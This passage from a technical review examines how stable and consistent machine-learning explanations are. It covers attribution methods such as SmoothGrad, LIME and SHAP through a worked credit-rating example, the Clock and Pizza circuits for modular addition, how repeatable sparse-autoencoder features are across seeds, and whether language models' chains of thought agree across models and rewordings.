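$$\mathrm{RIS}(x)=\max_{x'}\frac{\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|/\|E(f,x)\|}{\|x-x'\|/\|x\|}.$$

A value of 30 means that changing an image by 1% can change its attribution map by 30%.

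Recent measurements show how much the scale matters. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compared several methods on six image networks, using 100 images and 50 random perturbations of each. The methods included integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many copies of an image with random noise added, and the paper's own method, ERIG. ERIG follows the same path as integrated gradients but divides each change in the output among the pixels using weights that it keeps fairly even. These are the results for one of the networks, ResNet101, with lower values meaning more stability.

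| Method | Local Lipschitz estimate | Relative input stability |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.0307 | 30.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.0062 | 102.3 |
| ERIG | 0.0000038 | 1.1 |

SmoothGrad is about five times as stable as integrated gradients by the Lipschitz estimate, but only about a third as stable by relative input stability. ERIG is the most stable on both measures, but its advantage over integrated gradients falls from about 8,000-fold on the first to 28-fold on the second, so most of the larger advantage seems to come from the small numbers in ERIG's maps. SmoothGrad was more stable than integrated gradients on all six networks by the Lipschitz estimate, but on only four by relative input stability.

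The maps may have changed a lot even though the Lipschitz values are small. Random changes of up to 0.1 in each of an image's 150,528 numbers move it about 22 units in total, and dividing even a large change in its map by that distance gives a small ratio.

### The higher of two credit ratings

Suppose a model scores each applicant by the higher of two credit ratings, $f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$. One applicant has ratings of 1.00 and 0.99, and another has 0.99 and 1.00. Both score 1.00.

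For small changes, only the first rating affects the first applicant's score, so the gradient is (1, 0). For the second applicant it is (0, 1). The gradients are $\sqrt2$ apart and the applicants are $0.01\sqrt2$ apart, which gives a ratio of 100. If the ratings were 1.000 and 0.999 instead, the ratio would be 1,000, and it grows without limit as the two ratings get closer.

Integrated gradients do not help here. The gradient is (1, 0) along the whole straight line from (0, 0) to the first applicant, because the first rating is always higher there, and (0, 1) along the whole line to the second applicant.

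SmoothGrad does help, because some of its noisy copies fall on the other side of the boundary. Suppose it adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.1$ to each rating. The first rating's share is then the probability that its noisy value is the higher one:

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right)=\Phi(0.071)\approx0.528,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Shapley values that set hidden ratings to 0 are steadier still. For the first applicant, the first rating adds 1.00 if revealed first and 0.01 if revealed second, for an average of 0.505.

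| Method | Ratings (1.00, 0.99) | Ratings (0.99, 1.00) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, $\sigma=0.1$ | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 5.6 |
| Shapley values, hidden ratings set to 0 | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 1 |

In every row, the most important feature differs between the applicants. All four methods would therefore score as equally unstable on a measure based on rankings, even though the ratings are nearly tied under the last two.

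The gradient is correct for both applicants. If the first rating falls by 0.005, the first applicant's score drops to 0.995 and the second applicant's stays at 1.00. But if the first applicant's first rating falls by 0.10, the score drops only to 0.99, because the second rating then determines it. The gradient is a poor guide to any change larger than 0.01. Whether its flip reflects a real difference in the model's behaviour or is exaggerated by the method depends on how large a change the explanation is meant to cover.

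### Telling the causes apart

Run-to-run variation is the easiest cause to detect, because it shows up when the same instance is explained several times. Without this check, noise can hide a real difference. If SmoothGrad uses 50 noisy copies in the credit example, as it did in Myana and colleagues' tests, the first rating's share has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the real gap of 0.056 between the two applicants. The noise does not shrink as the applicants get closer together, so the ratio of noise to distance grows.

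This may have inflated some published figures. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) compared the stability of several methods, using 100 samples for LIME and SHAP. Müller and colleagues settled on three times as many for other data and models.

A method can also exaggerate small differences without any randomness. LIME for tabular data usually sorts each numerical feature into bins before fitting its linear model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2024) point out in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* that two instances whose features all fall in the same bins get exactly the same explanation if LIME draws enough samples. But if one bin ends at an income of €30,000, two applicants with incomes of €29,999 and €30,001 can get completely different explanations, however smooth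 the model is.

Comparing linear and nonlinear models helps to show when the model contributes to the instability. On artificial data with two features, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations of a linear classifier, but their explanations of a neural network varied considerably between some neighbouring instances. If the methods alone were at fault, the explanations of both classifiers would probably have been unstable.

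Some measures take the model's behaviour into account. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (Conti, Parafita and Brando, 2026) describes relative output stability, which replaces the distance between the inputs with the distance between the model's raw outputs, so that an explanation may change a lot if the output does too. But two instances can have the same output while the model responds differently to changes around them. In the credit example the outputs are equal, so the measure would divide by zero and treat the gradient as infinitely unstable, although it is correct at both points.

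Local surrogate stability, as *There is More to Attention* (2025) describes it, comes closer to what is needed. It builds a simple approximation of the model's behaviour near the instance and penalises explanations that change when that behaviour does not. But it builds the approximation from the explanation method being tested, so the two are not independent.

Myana and colleagues separate the causes mathematically for ERIG. If $w_i$ is feature $i$'s weight at a point on the path and $\dot f$ is the rate at which the output changes there, then for a small change in the instance

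$$\Delta E_i\approx\int_0^1 w_i\,\Delta\dot f\,dt+\int_0^1\Delta w_i\,\dot f\,dt.$$

The first integral is the effect of a change in the model's output along the path. The second is the effect of sharing the output differently among the features. In the credit example, the second integral contains the whole change, since the output rises from 0 to 1 in the same way for both applicants. The weights change because the model's gradient really does change, so the second integral is not just a fault of the method. Myana and colleagues accept that both parts are informative, and try to keep the second from overwhelming the first.

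### LIME and SHAP from run to run

Each run of LIME creates new random variations of the instance. With tabular data, LIME then usually chooses a few features with lasso, a form of regression that drops the weaker ones, and fits its final model to those alone. These steps can magnify the noise from random sampling, because when two features are almost equally useful, a small difference between samples decides which one appears in the explanation.

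*S-LIME* (2021) reports an experiment in which LIME explained a random forest's prediction for one case of suspected breast cancer 100 times, choosing five features each time. Only three features appeared consistently.

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two indices for such repeated runs. The variables stability index (VSI) is the average share of chosen features that two runs have in common. Suppose three runs choose these features:

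- income, debt and savings
- income, debt and age
- income, debt and savings

The three pairs of runs share 2/3, all and 2/3 of their features, so their average, the VSI, is 7/9, or 78%. In the breast-cancer case, the VSI was at least 60% if the three consistent features appeared in every run. With a VSI around 60%, two of the five stated reasons may still be due to chance.

The coefficients stability index (CSI) checks whether a feature that appears in several runs has the same coefficient in each. Visani and colleagues compare the runs using confidence intervals based on how much a coefficient should vary through sampling alone. The CSI catches cases that the VSI misses, such as income counting strongly towards approval in one run and only weakly in another. But noisier runs have wider confidence intervals, so their coefficients can differ more and still count as equal.

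Kernel SHAP has two sources of randomness: the groups of features that it tries and the background data from which it fills in hidden values. Conti and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times on each of 50 instances from four datasets, using the same background data and number of samples for both methods. They then asked how far down each ranking the order could be trusted. To do this they estimated the distribution $p$ of each feature's attribution over the 50 runs, and measured the separation between two features by

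$$d(p,q)=1-\frac{\int\min(p,q)}{\int\max(p,q)}.$$

The separation is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it is 0.55 when their averages are one standard deviation apart and 0.81 when they are two apart. An explanation is $k$-stable if $k$ is the largest number for which its top $k$ features are all separated from each other by at least a chosen threshold.

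SHAP was usually more stable than LIME. For a random forest, SHAP's explanations were at least as stable as LIME's on every instance in two of the datasets, on 96% of instances in a third and on 74% in the fourth. In the first two datasets, SHAP's results were practically identical in every run.

A low $k$ can come from a tie between features rather than from noise. In the lender's model that accepts either a job or a guarantor, the two features have equal Shapley values, so they have no true order and $k$ is 1 even if every run gives the correct answer.

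Hwang and colleagues found much more variation in SHAP, probably because they drew 100 new background instances at random for each run. With eight features, a program can try all 256 groups of features, so the results vary between runs only if the background changes. For one neural network trained on credit records, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs. Choosing the 100 instances more carefully, with a method called "compress then explain", reduced this only to 32.0%. On two smaller datasets, however, the same network's top feature stayed the same in about 96–97% of runs.

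On the two larger datasets, drawing new background data generally changed SHAP explanations more than retraining the model did, while on the two smaller ones retraining usually changed them more. On the credit records, several models' explanations varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones, possibly because when features' contributions are small, the gaps between them are small too.

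### Smoother models and smoothed explanations

Khan and colleagues studied how the stability of explanations depends on the model. Their measure, astuteness, is the probability that two nearby instances get explanations that differ by no more than a chosen multiple $\lambda$ of the distance between them:

$$A_{r,\lambda}=P\bigl(\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|\le\lambda\|x-x'\|\;\big|\;\|x-x'\|\le r\bigr).$$

Unlike the local Lipschitz estimate, which depends on the worst neighbour, astuteness describes how common instability is among pairs of instances from the data.

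They proved that smoother models have more astute Shapley values. Suppose the model's output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, and hidden features are set to 0. Hiding features can only bring two instances closer together, so the output for any group of features differs between them by at most $L\|x-x'\|$. A feature's Shapley value averages the differences between two such outputs, so it changes by at most twice that. Over all $d$ features, the attribution therefore satisfies

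$$\|E(f,x)-E(f,x')\|\le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

In the credit example, $L$ is 1 and $d$ is 2, so the limit is 2.83, and the actual ratio was 1. For an image with 150,528 numbers, the limit is 776 times $L$, which is too loose to guarantee much. Khan and colleagues also give a version for models that are smooth only with some probability, but it requires more assumptions about inputs with hidden features.

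The result does not extend to gradients. The credit model's output is as smooth as the theorem requires, but its gradient still jumps. Stable gradients require a limit on how fast the gradient itself changes, and the theorem's condition limits only how fast the output changes.

Khan and colleagues trained the same four-layer network with a strong limit on $L$, a weak one and none. The stronger the limit, the smaller the $\lambda$ at which astuteness reached 1, for SHAP and two other methods. They also compared LIME and SHAP on four standard datasets. LIME had higher astuteness on all four for neural networks, but SHAP had higher astuteness on three for logistic regression. LIME can therefore be steadier than SHAP across similar instances, even though Conti and colleagues found it less steady from run to run. The two studies used different data and models, and astuteness also depends on the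 scale of the attributions, so LIME may have scored higher partly because its attributions were smaller.

Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, obtained a guarantee by smoothing the explanation instead of the model. They studied SmoothGrad and a simplified LIME, which they call continuous LIME. It draws Gaussian variations of the instance and fits a linear model to them, without bins, distance weights or a cap on the number of features. With unlimited samples the two methods give the same explanation, in which feature $i$ gets

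$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}\bigl(a_i,f(a)\bigr)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $a$ is a noisy copy of the instance. Continuous LIME would therefore also give the first credit applicant (0.528, 0.472).

They state that the ratio for both methods cannot exceed $G/(2\sigma)$, where $G$ is the largest size of the model's gradient. Their proof measures size as straight-line length, so $G$ is 1 in the credit example, where the gradient is always (1, 0) or (0, 1). With $\sigma=0.1$ the limit would be 5, but the actual ratio is 5.6, so the stated limit cannot be right.

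The cause is a missing factor of 2. One step of the proof treats the total absolute difference between two probability distributions as their total variation distance. In the inequality that the proof applies next, total variation is only half of that difference. With this corrected, the limit is

$$\frac{G}{\sigma},$$

or 10 in the example. The correction leaves the main conclusions intact. Wider noise still gives a more stable explanation, the limit does not depend on the number of features, and the gradient may jump as sharply as it does in the credit model.

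### Remedies and their costs

Drawing more samples reduces run-to-run variation but takes time, because halving the random error requires about four times as many samples. In the credit example, SmoothGrad would need about 2,500 noisy copies to reduce the standard error from 0.07 to 0.01. *S-LIME* notes that it is hard to tell in advance how many samples are enough. In Hwang and colleagues' study, one SHAP run on 9,000 credit records took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per explanation. Five runs took five times as long. They recommend reporting how explanations vary over repeated runs, which at least shows users how much of a ranking is due to chance.

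Agarwal and colleagues derived sample sizes that guarantee a given precision. The number of samples SmoothGrad needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, while the number continuous LIME needs grows slightly faster than the number of features. In practice, both needed far fewer samples than the theory requires. On data about bankruptcies and online shopping, the two methods nearly agreed after about 100 samples. Narrower noise also required fewer samples, although wider noise gives a better guarantee of stability once the sample is large enough.

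Fixing the random choices takes less computation. If SmoothGrad adds the same 50 noise values to both credit applicants, on average only about three of the 50 gradients differ between them. Two identical applicants would get identical explanations. But the explanation still depends on an arbitrary draw, and a different draw could reverse the ranking for both applicants. A fixed random seed also may not have the intended effect. Hwang and colleagues found that their seed did not control how Kernel SHAP selected groups of features.

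Another option is to replace the random choices with a summary of the data. Hwang and colleagues tried K-means, which represents the background data by the centres of a few clusters. This greatly reduced run-to-run variation, but made the explanations less similar to those based on the full training data. For a decision tree trained on the credit records, 89% of K-means explanations differed notably from the full-data version in their top three features, compared with 6% for random backgrounds. Visani and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in a version of LIME that uses training instances instead of random variations. This version gives the same result every time, but may fit the model badly where there are few training instances.

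Smoothing reduces jumps in the gradient but can hide what the model does. Suppose an applicant has ratings of 1.00 and 0.70, so the first clearly determines the score. With $\sigma=0.1$, SmoothGrad gives the first rating 0.98 of the credit. With $\sigma=1$, it gives only 0.58, because the noise is much larger than the 0.30 difference between the ratings. *OptiLIME* (2020) addresses a similar trade-off in LIME by searching for the highest stability at which the linear model still fits well near the instance.

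Myana and colleagues' results suggest that this drawback can be large for images. They tested each map by revealing pixels in order of importance and recording how quickly the network became confident. SmoothGrad did worse than integrated gradients on all six networks. On ResNet101, for example, SmoothGrad scored 0.18 and integrated gradients scored 0.40. Smoothing may not be the only reason for the gap, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

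ERIG performed well on this test, but it has a cost that such tests cannot detect. At each point on the path, its weight for feature $i$ is

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(g_i^2/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(g_j^2/\tau)},$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient for that feature and a larger $\tau$ makes the weights more even. With $\tau=3$, the value that Myana and colleagues recommend, the two credit applicants get (0.58, 0.42) and (0.42, 0.58), which lowers the ratio from 100 to 16.5. But a model that outputs the first rating and ignores the second also has a gradient of (1, 0). ERIG would give the ignored rating 0.42 of the credit there too. The pixel-revealing test uses only the order of the pixels, so it would not notice that irrelevant features receive almost as much credit as relevant ones.

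Developers can also build stability into the model. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's self-explaining networks calculate their output as

$$f(x)=\sum_i\theta_i(x)\,h_i(x),$$

where the $h_i$ are input features or learned concepts, such as a diagonal stroke in a digit, and the $\theta_i$ serve as the explanation. When the $h_i$ are the input features themselves, training adds a penalty proportional to $\|\nabla f(x)-\theta(x)\|$. This is 0 if the network behaves like a linear model with weights $\theta(x)$ near the instance.

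On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% at its strongest setting. On some other data, a moderate penalty improved accuracy. The resulting explanations were much more stable than those of LIME, SHAP and the other methods tested. However, the penalty does not rule out sudden jumps in the explanation. The credit model fits the formula exactly if $\theta$ is (1, 0) when the first rating is higher and (0, 1) when the second is. The explanation then flips at the boundary between the two cases, but the penalty is 0 everywhere else.

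Self-explaining networks and limits on $L$ both require training a new model, so neither can explain the decisions of a model already in use. Retraining may also change the reasons for a prediction, as the comparisons of equally accurate models showed.

A certified guarantee would go further than any of these by proving that no change below a certain size can alter an explanation by more than a stated amount. The corrected limit for SmoothGrad provides one in the credit example. For the applicant with ratings of 1.00 and 0.70 and $\sigma=0.1$, the attribution would have to move 0.68 units before the two ratings tied. It can move at most 10 times as far as the applicant does, so the first rating must stay ranked first under any change smaller than 0.068. The true distance to a tie is 0.21, so the guarantee is correct but conservative. It also assumes unlimited samples, so a real calculation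 would have to allow for random error.

This is much harder for deep networks. Myana and colleagues note that the constants in such limits are generally impossible to calculate for them. Networks designed to keep $L$ at 1 or below are an exception. Agarwal and colleagues mention earlier work by Alexander Levine and colleagues on a modified SmoothGrad that keeps only the most important features. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey still listed certified attributions as a goal for future research.

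## Do the two properties apply to language models and to the inner workings of networks?

Attributions explain a prediction by its inputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead tries to explain the steps by which a network calculates its output, and language models can write out reasons for their own answers. Consistency applies to both of these other kinds of explanation. Stability applies to written reasons, which may change when someone rewords a question, but not to an account of a network's whole algorithm, because that is a global explanation. Deciding whether two algorithms or two paragraphs are similar is harder than comparing two lists of numbers.

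### Two networks that add in different ways

Like the two exclusive-or circuits, trained networks can carry out the same task in different ways. Early evidence came from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, so 11 + 4 = 3. Neel Nanda and colleagues had found that a small network trained on such sums used a method known as the Clock. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues found that very similar networks often used a different method, which they named the Pizza.

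Their networks added numbers from 0 to 58, but twelve numbers are easier to follow. In both methods, the network places the numbers around a circle, with $n$ at an angle of $30n$ degrees. The Clock then works out 11 + 4 like this:

1. Place 11 at 330° and 4 at 120°.
2. Add the angles. The total is 450°, which is the same direction as 90°.
3. Pick the number at 90°, which is 3.

The network adds the angles by multiplying the numbers' coordinates, using identities such as $\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta$.

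The Pizza uses the same circle but needs no multiplication:

1. Place 11 and 4 at the same angles as before. Their coordinates are (0.87, −0.50) and (−0.50, 0.87).
2. Average the coordinates. The result is (0.18, 0.18), a point inside the circle at an angle of 45°.
3. Double the angle to 90° and pick 3.

For 10 + 5, the average is (−0.18, −0.18), on the opposite side of the centre at 225°. Doubling this gives 450°, the same direction as 90°, so the answer is again 3. The averages of all pairs that add up to 3 lie on this line through the centre, and each answer has its own pair of opposite slices around such a line. The network approximately doubles the angle with absolute values, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$.

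The Pizza fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 1 and 7 is the exact centre, and so is the average of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. The two methods' scores for a candidate answer $c$ show the problem:

$$\text{Clock: }\cos\bigl(30^\circ(a+b-c)\bigr),\qquad \text{Pizza: }\bigl|\cos\bigl(15^\circ(a-b)\bigr)\bigr|\cos\bigl(30^\circ(a+b-c)\bigr).$$

| Sum | Clock: score of right answer | Clock: lead over next answer | Pizza: score of right answer | Pizza: lead over next answer |
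|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 11 + 4 = 3 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

Trained networks overcome this weakness by combining several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. One Pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with a single circle, 91.4% with three and 100% with all six. The weakness also helped Zhong and colleagues identify the method. When they isolated one of this network's circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%.

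Which method a network used depended on its design. The networks were small transformers, the type behind most language models. Transformers have a component called attention, which can multiply one part of the input by another. As Zhong and colleagues turned attention down, the networks switched quite sharply from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles, so there were also other methods.

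A Clock network and a Pizza network can both answer every sum correctly, in which case their labels are the same for every input, although their scores differ. An attribution for the label is therefore the same for both networks. For example, with twelve equally likely numbers, knowing only one of the two numbers in a sum leaves the probability of the answer 3 at 1/12, so each number has a Shapley value of 11/24 in either network.

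*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the two methods are versions of the same abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number from 1 to 12 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In both kinds of network, groups of neurons respond to numbers at roughly even intervals, such as every fourth number, and several groups together single out the answer. So the explanations of the two networks are consistent at the level of the abstract algorithm but inconsistent at the level of individual operations.

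### How many explanations fit one network?

Comparing the mechanisms of two networks is harder if many explanations fit even one network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether this happens in networks small enough for a program to check a vast number of possible explanations. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computed exclusive-or perfectly.

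They first looked for circuits, which are parts of a network that give the right output on their own, and found 85 in this network. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, but a neuron can often be interpreted as more than one gate. For example, a neuron might have a value of 0 when both its inputs are off, 0.5 when one is on and 1 when both are on. It is an OR gate if the cut-off for "on" is 0.25, and an AND gate if the cut-off is 0.75. Either interpretation is valid if the later neurons have interpretations that fit it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

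Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that carry out its steps. The neurons pass the test if changing them affects the network's output in the same way that changing the result of the corresponding step affects the algorithm's output. They tried two algorithms for exclusive-or. Both passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

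These counts probably exaggerate how different the explanations are, because two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection. Exclusive-or is also easy to reproduce, with only four input combinations. Networks that learned up to four tasks at once had fewer valid explanations, so more demanding training may reduce the number.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose with network size, from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network had exactly one. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can count the circuits in a large language model this way, so it is unknown whether the problem is as severe there.

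Preferring the simplest explanation did not single out one candidate. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, such as requiring an explanation to account for the neurons it leaves out. Without such a test, two researchers could study identical copies of a network, find different circuits and wrongly conclude that the networks work differently.

### Do the features of a language model reappear?

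The same problem affects sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools for looking inside language models. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a long list of patterns from a language model's internal activity and describes the activity at any moment as a combination of a few of them. Researchers try to describe what each pattern detects, such as adverbs of frequency. They call these patterns features, a different use of the word from input features such as income.

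Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data from the same language model, changing only the random seed. Each feature has one direction for detecting its pattern and another for reconstructing it. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two autoencoders twice, once by each kind of direction, to maximize the pairs' overall similarity. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones).

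Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, and smaller ones trained on Pythia 160M shared 42%. Among nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

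Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position*. They report 0.80 for Pythia 160M, but this is the average similarity of paired features, not the share that match. Two pairs with similarities of 0.95 and 0.65 also average 0.80, although only one would reach 0.7. They also chose each autoencoder's settings to maximize this average. Their autoencoders had half as many features as those Paulo and Belrose used for the same model, and smaller autoencoders tend to share more of their features.

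Paulo and Belrose found that TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, were less repeatable than an older design, but Song and colleagues found them among the most repeatable. The difference in tuning may partly explain these conflicting results. Song and colleagues also found that common features were much more repeatable than rare ones, with average similarities of 0.96 for the most frequent and 0.51 for the rarest.

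Song and colleagues want researchers to report routinely how repeatable their features are. If features were repeatable, researchers could reuse their descriptions instead of starting again with each new autoencoder. Researchers who try to change a model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing a feature also assume that the feature is well defined. One objection is that a description can be useful even if others are possible, and that too much concern with repeatability could hold back exploratory work. Song and colleagues accept that a single run is enough for exploration, but want claims about matters such as safety to be supported by measured repeatability.

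The share of features that recur across seeds is reasonable to report but risky to optimize for. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights, and the share of surviving features that recurred across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most features died during training. In one configuration, only 1,699 of 16,384 survived, so the number of shared features would have risen from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller increase than the percentages suggest.

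Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that autoencoders learn the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens (pieces of text). For the language model Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity nearly as well as the one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its features strictly matched, compared with 29% for one trained on 50 million.

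One explanation is that autoencoders find the same region of a model's activity but divide it up differently. Suppose one run learns three features along perpendicular axes, and another learns these three:

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\qquad \tfrac13(-1,2,2),\qquad \tfrac13(2,-1,2).$$

They are also perpendicular to each other and span the same three-dimensional space. But no feature from one run has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature from the other run, so none would count as shared.

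Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in 96 autoencoders trained on GPT-2. Matching features only by their reconstruction directions, with the same threshold of 0.7, they found that a feature had on average a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that rarely reappeared often responded to surface details such as fragments of words, and together they covered a similar region in every run. Removing them also did little harm. It damaged the reconstruction much less than removing a quarter as many stable features did.

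### Is the tool inconsistent, or the model?

All these experiments used the same language model throughout, so the differences came from the autoencoders. These researchers therefore use "feature consistency" to mean agreement between training runs, and a low figure does not mean that different language models work differently. One could test whether they do by training several autoencoders on each model and checking whether features differ more between models than between runs on the same model.

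Reusing a seed can cause the opposite error. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues matched features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned that all the autoencoders had started from the same seed, and they think the good matches probably depended on that shared seed.

Features can be accurate even when they differ between training runs. Song and colleagues generated artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders that could learn up to 160. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones but only 0.77 to those from another run. An autoencoder with more capacity than it needs can learn several good approximations of one true feature, and these can vary from run to run. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting stability across seeds and describing an autoencoder's features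 as one valid decomposition instead of the true one.

### Do different language models give the same reasons?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but this reasoning may not describe what produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives three reasons to doubt such explanations. A model has no access to the internal process that generates its output, asking for an explanation can change the answer, and the model may write something misleading that sounds right or pleases the user.

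Agreement between written explanations is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between computations. If the Clock and Pizza networks could write, both might explain 11 + 4 = 3 by saying that they added the numbers and subtracted 12. Their explanations would agree, but neither network computes the answer that way.

Direct comparisons of different models' reasons for the same answer seem to be rare. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) comes close by comparing the reasons that panels of human experts, Claude Opus and GPT gave for their risk estimates. An automated judge checked each text for 11 patterns of reasoning, such as hedging or starting from a baseline. All three panels drew on the same kinds of constraints at broadly similar rates. On average, GPT used the patterns more often than the humans did by 26 percentage points, and Opus by 9, but GPT's texts were about three times as long as the humans'.

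This is limited evidence of consistency, because the panels did not have to give the same estimates. Similar overall rates can also hide differences on individual questions, and Watson and colleagues' measure has the same weakness.

Classifying reasons is also difficult. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026), native speakers of eleven languages and several language models judged 179 pieces of reasoning. They agreed on which answers were right, but not on why the others were wrong.

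### Can one model's reasoning lead another to the same answer?

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, replaced models' own reasoning with reasoning from elsewhere. They tested five open models on 100 questions from MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations based on patients' notes. Another language model first removed any explicit statement of the answer from this reasoning. Sharing the reasoning raised the models' rate of agreement on answers from 25% to 66%.

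However, removing the answer still leaves the intermediate results. If the reasoning for a body mass index gives the weight as 70 kg and the squared height as 3.06 m², the other model only has to divide. It may then reach the same answer even if it would not reason that way on its own.

The models also converged on wrong answers. Reasoning from the smallest model reduced GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy from 43% to 24%. In another experiment, Pal and colleagues trained a small model further on medical calculations. Its reasoning then led other models to the same answer 39% of the time, up from 11%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

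*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tested how much a written explanation reveals about the model that wrote it. A judge tried to predict models' answers with and without seeing a chain of thought. Reasoning from a Llama model improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2. About three quarters of the benefit carried over to other models, so most of it probably came from information about the question rather than about how Llama reached its answer.

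### Do reasons survive a rewording of the question?

Asking one model the same question in different words tests stability. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) used translations as the rewordings. They gave six models questions from three test sets in seven languages, and compared two chains of thought only when both led to the correct answer. They matched each step in one chain with the most similar step in the other. On their similarity scale, 0 is typical of unrelated sentences and 1 is typical of a direct translation.

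The average step-by-step similarity was between 0.50 and 0.63 for every model and test set. A simpler measure that compares whole texts gave 0.77 to 0.86. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the step-by-step measure agreed better with bilingual readers' ratings. For 120 pairs of texts from one model, it had correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 with the ratings in two language pairs, while the whole-text measure had almost no correlation with them. The readers mostly noticed missing steps, different levels of detail and changes in order.

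Sun and colleagues also paraphrased questions in English for two of the models. The reasoning was more similar between two English wordings than between English and other languages for 272 of 337 questions, but the average gain in similarity was only 0.09. This suggests that reasoning also varies considerably between paraphrases in the same language. Some of this variation could be chance, because they did not repeat identical questions to measure how much the reasoning changed between runs.

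Their measure may also miss contradictions because it compares sentences by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that contradictory claims can have similar embeddings. It proposes checking whether each claim implies the other, and applies this check to repeated answers to the same question. Even when nearly all the answers agree, the explanations behind them can contradict each other.

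Models' descriptions of their own state can also change with wording. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) tested four leading models of 2025 by changing the meaning of the context while keeping their functional state the same. Claude Opus 4.5's average rating of how unpleasant its situation was fell from 4.00 to 2.55 after it called a tool named "reset_state", and the other three models' ratings also fell. The models gave ratings rather than reasons for an answer, but the results show that a label can change a self-report even when the state it is supposed to describe stays the same.

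Differences in reasoning can still be useful to someone checking a model's answers. A model can give the same wrong answer in two languages, and comparing only the answers won't expose the error. Sun and colleagues ranked pairs of matching answers by how similar their reasoning was, and the least similar quarter contained 44% of the shared errors, compared with 25% expected by chance. This was largely because both errors and differences in reasoning were more common on hard questions. Only about 2% of all the pairs shared a wrong answer, so most pairs with dissimilar reasoning were still correct.

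## Is a more consistent or more stable explanation a better one?

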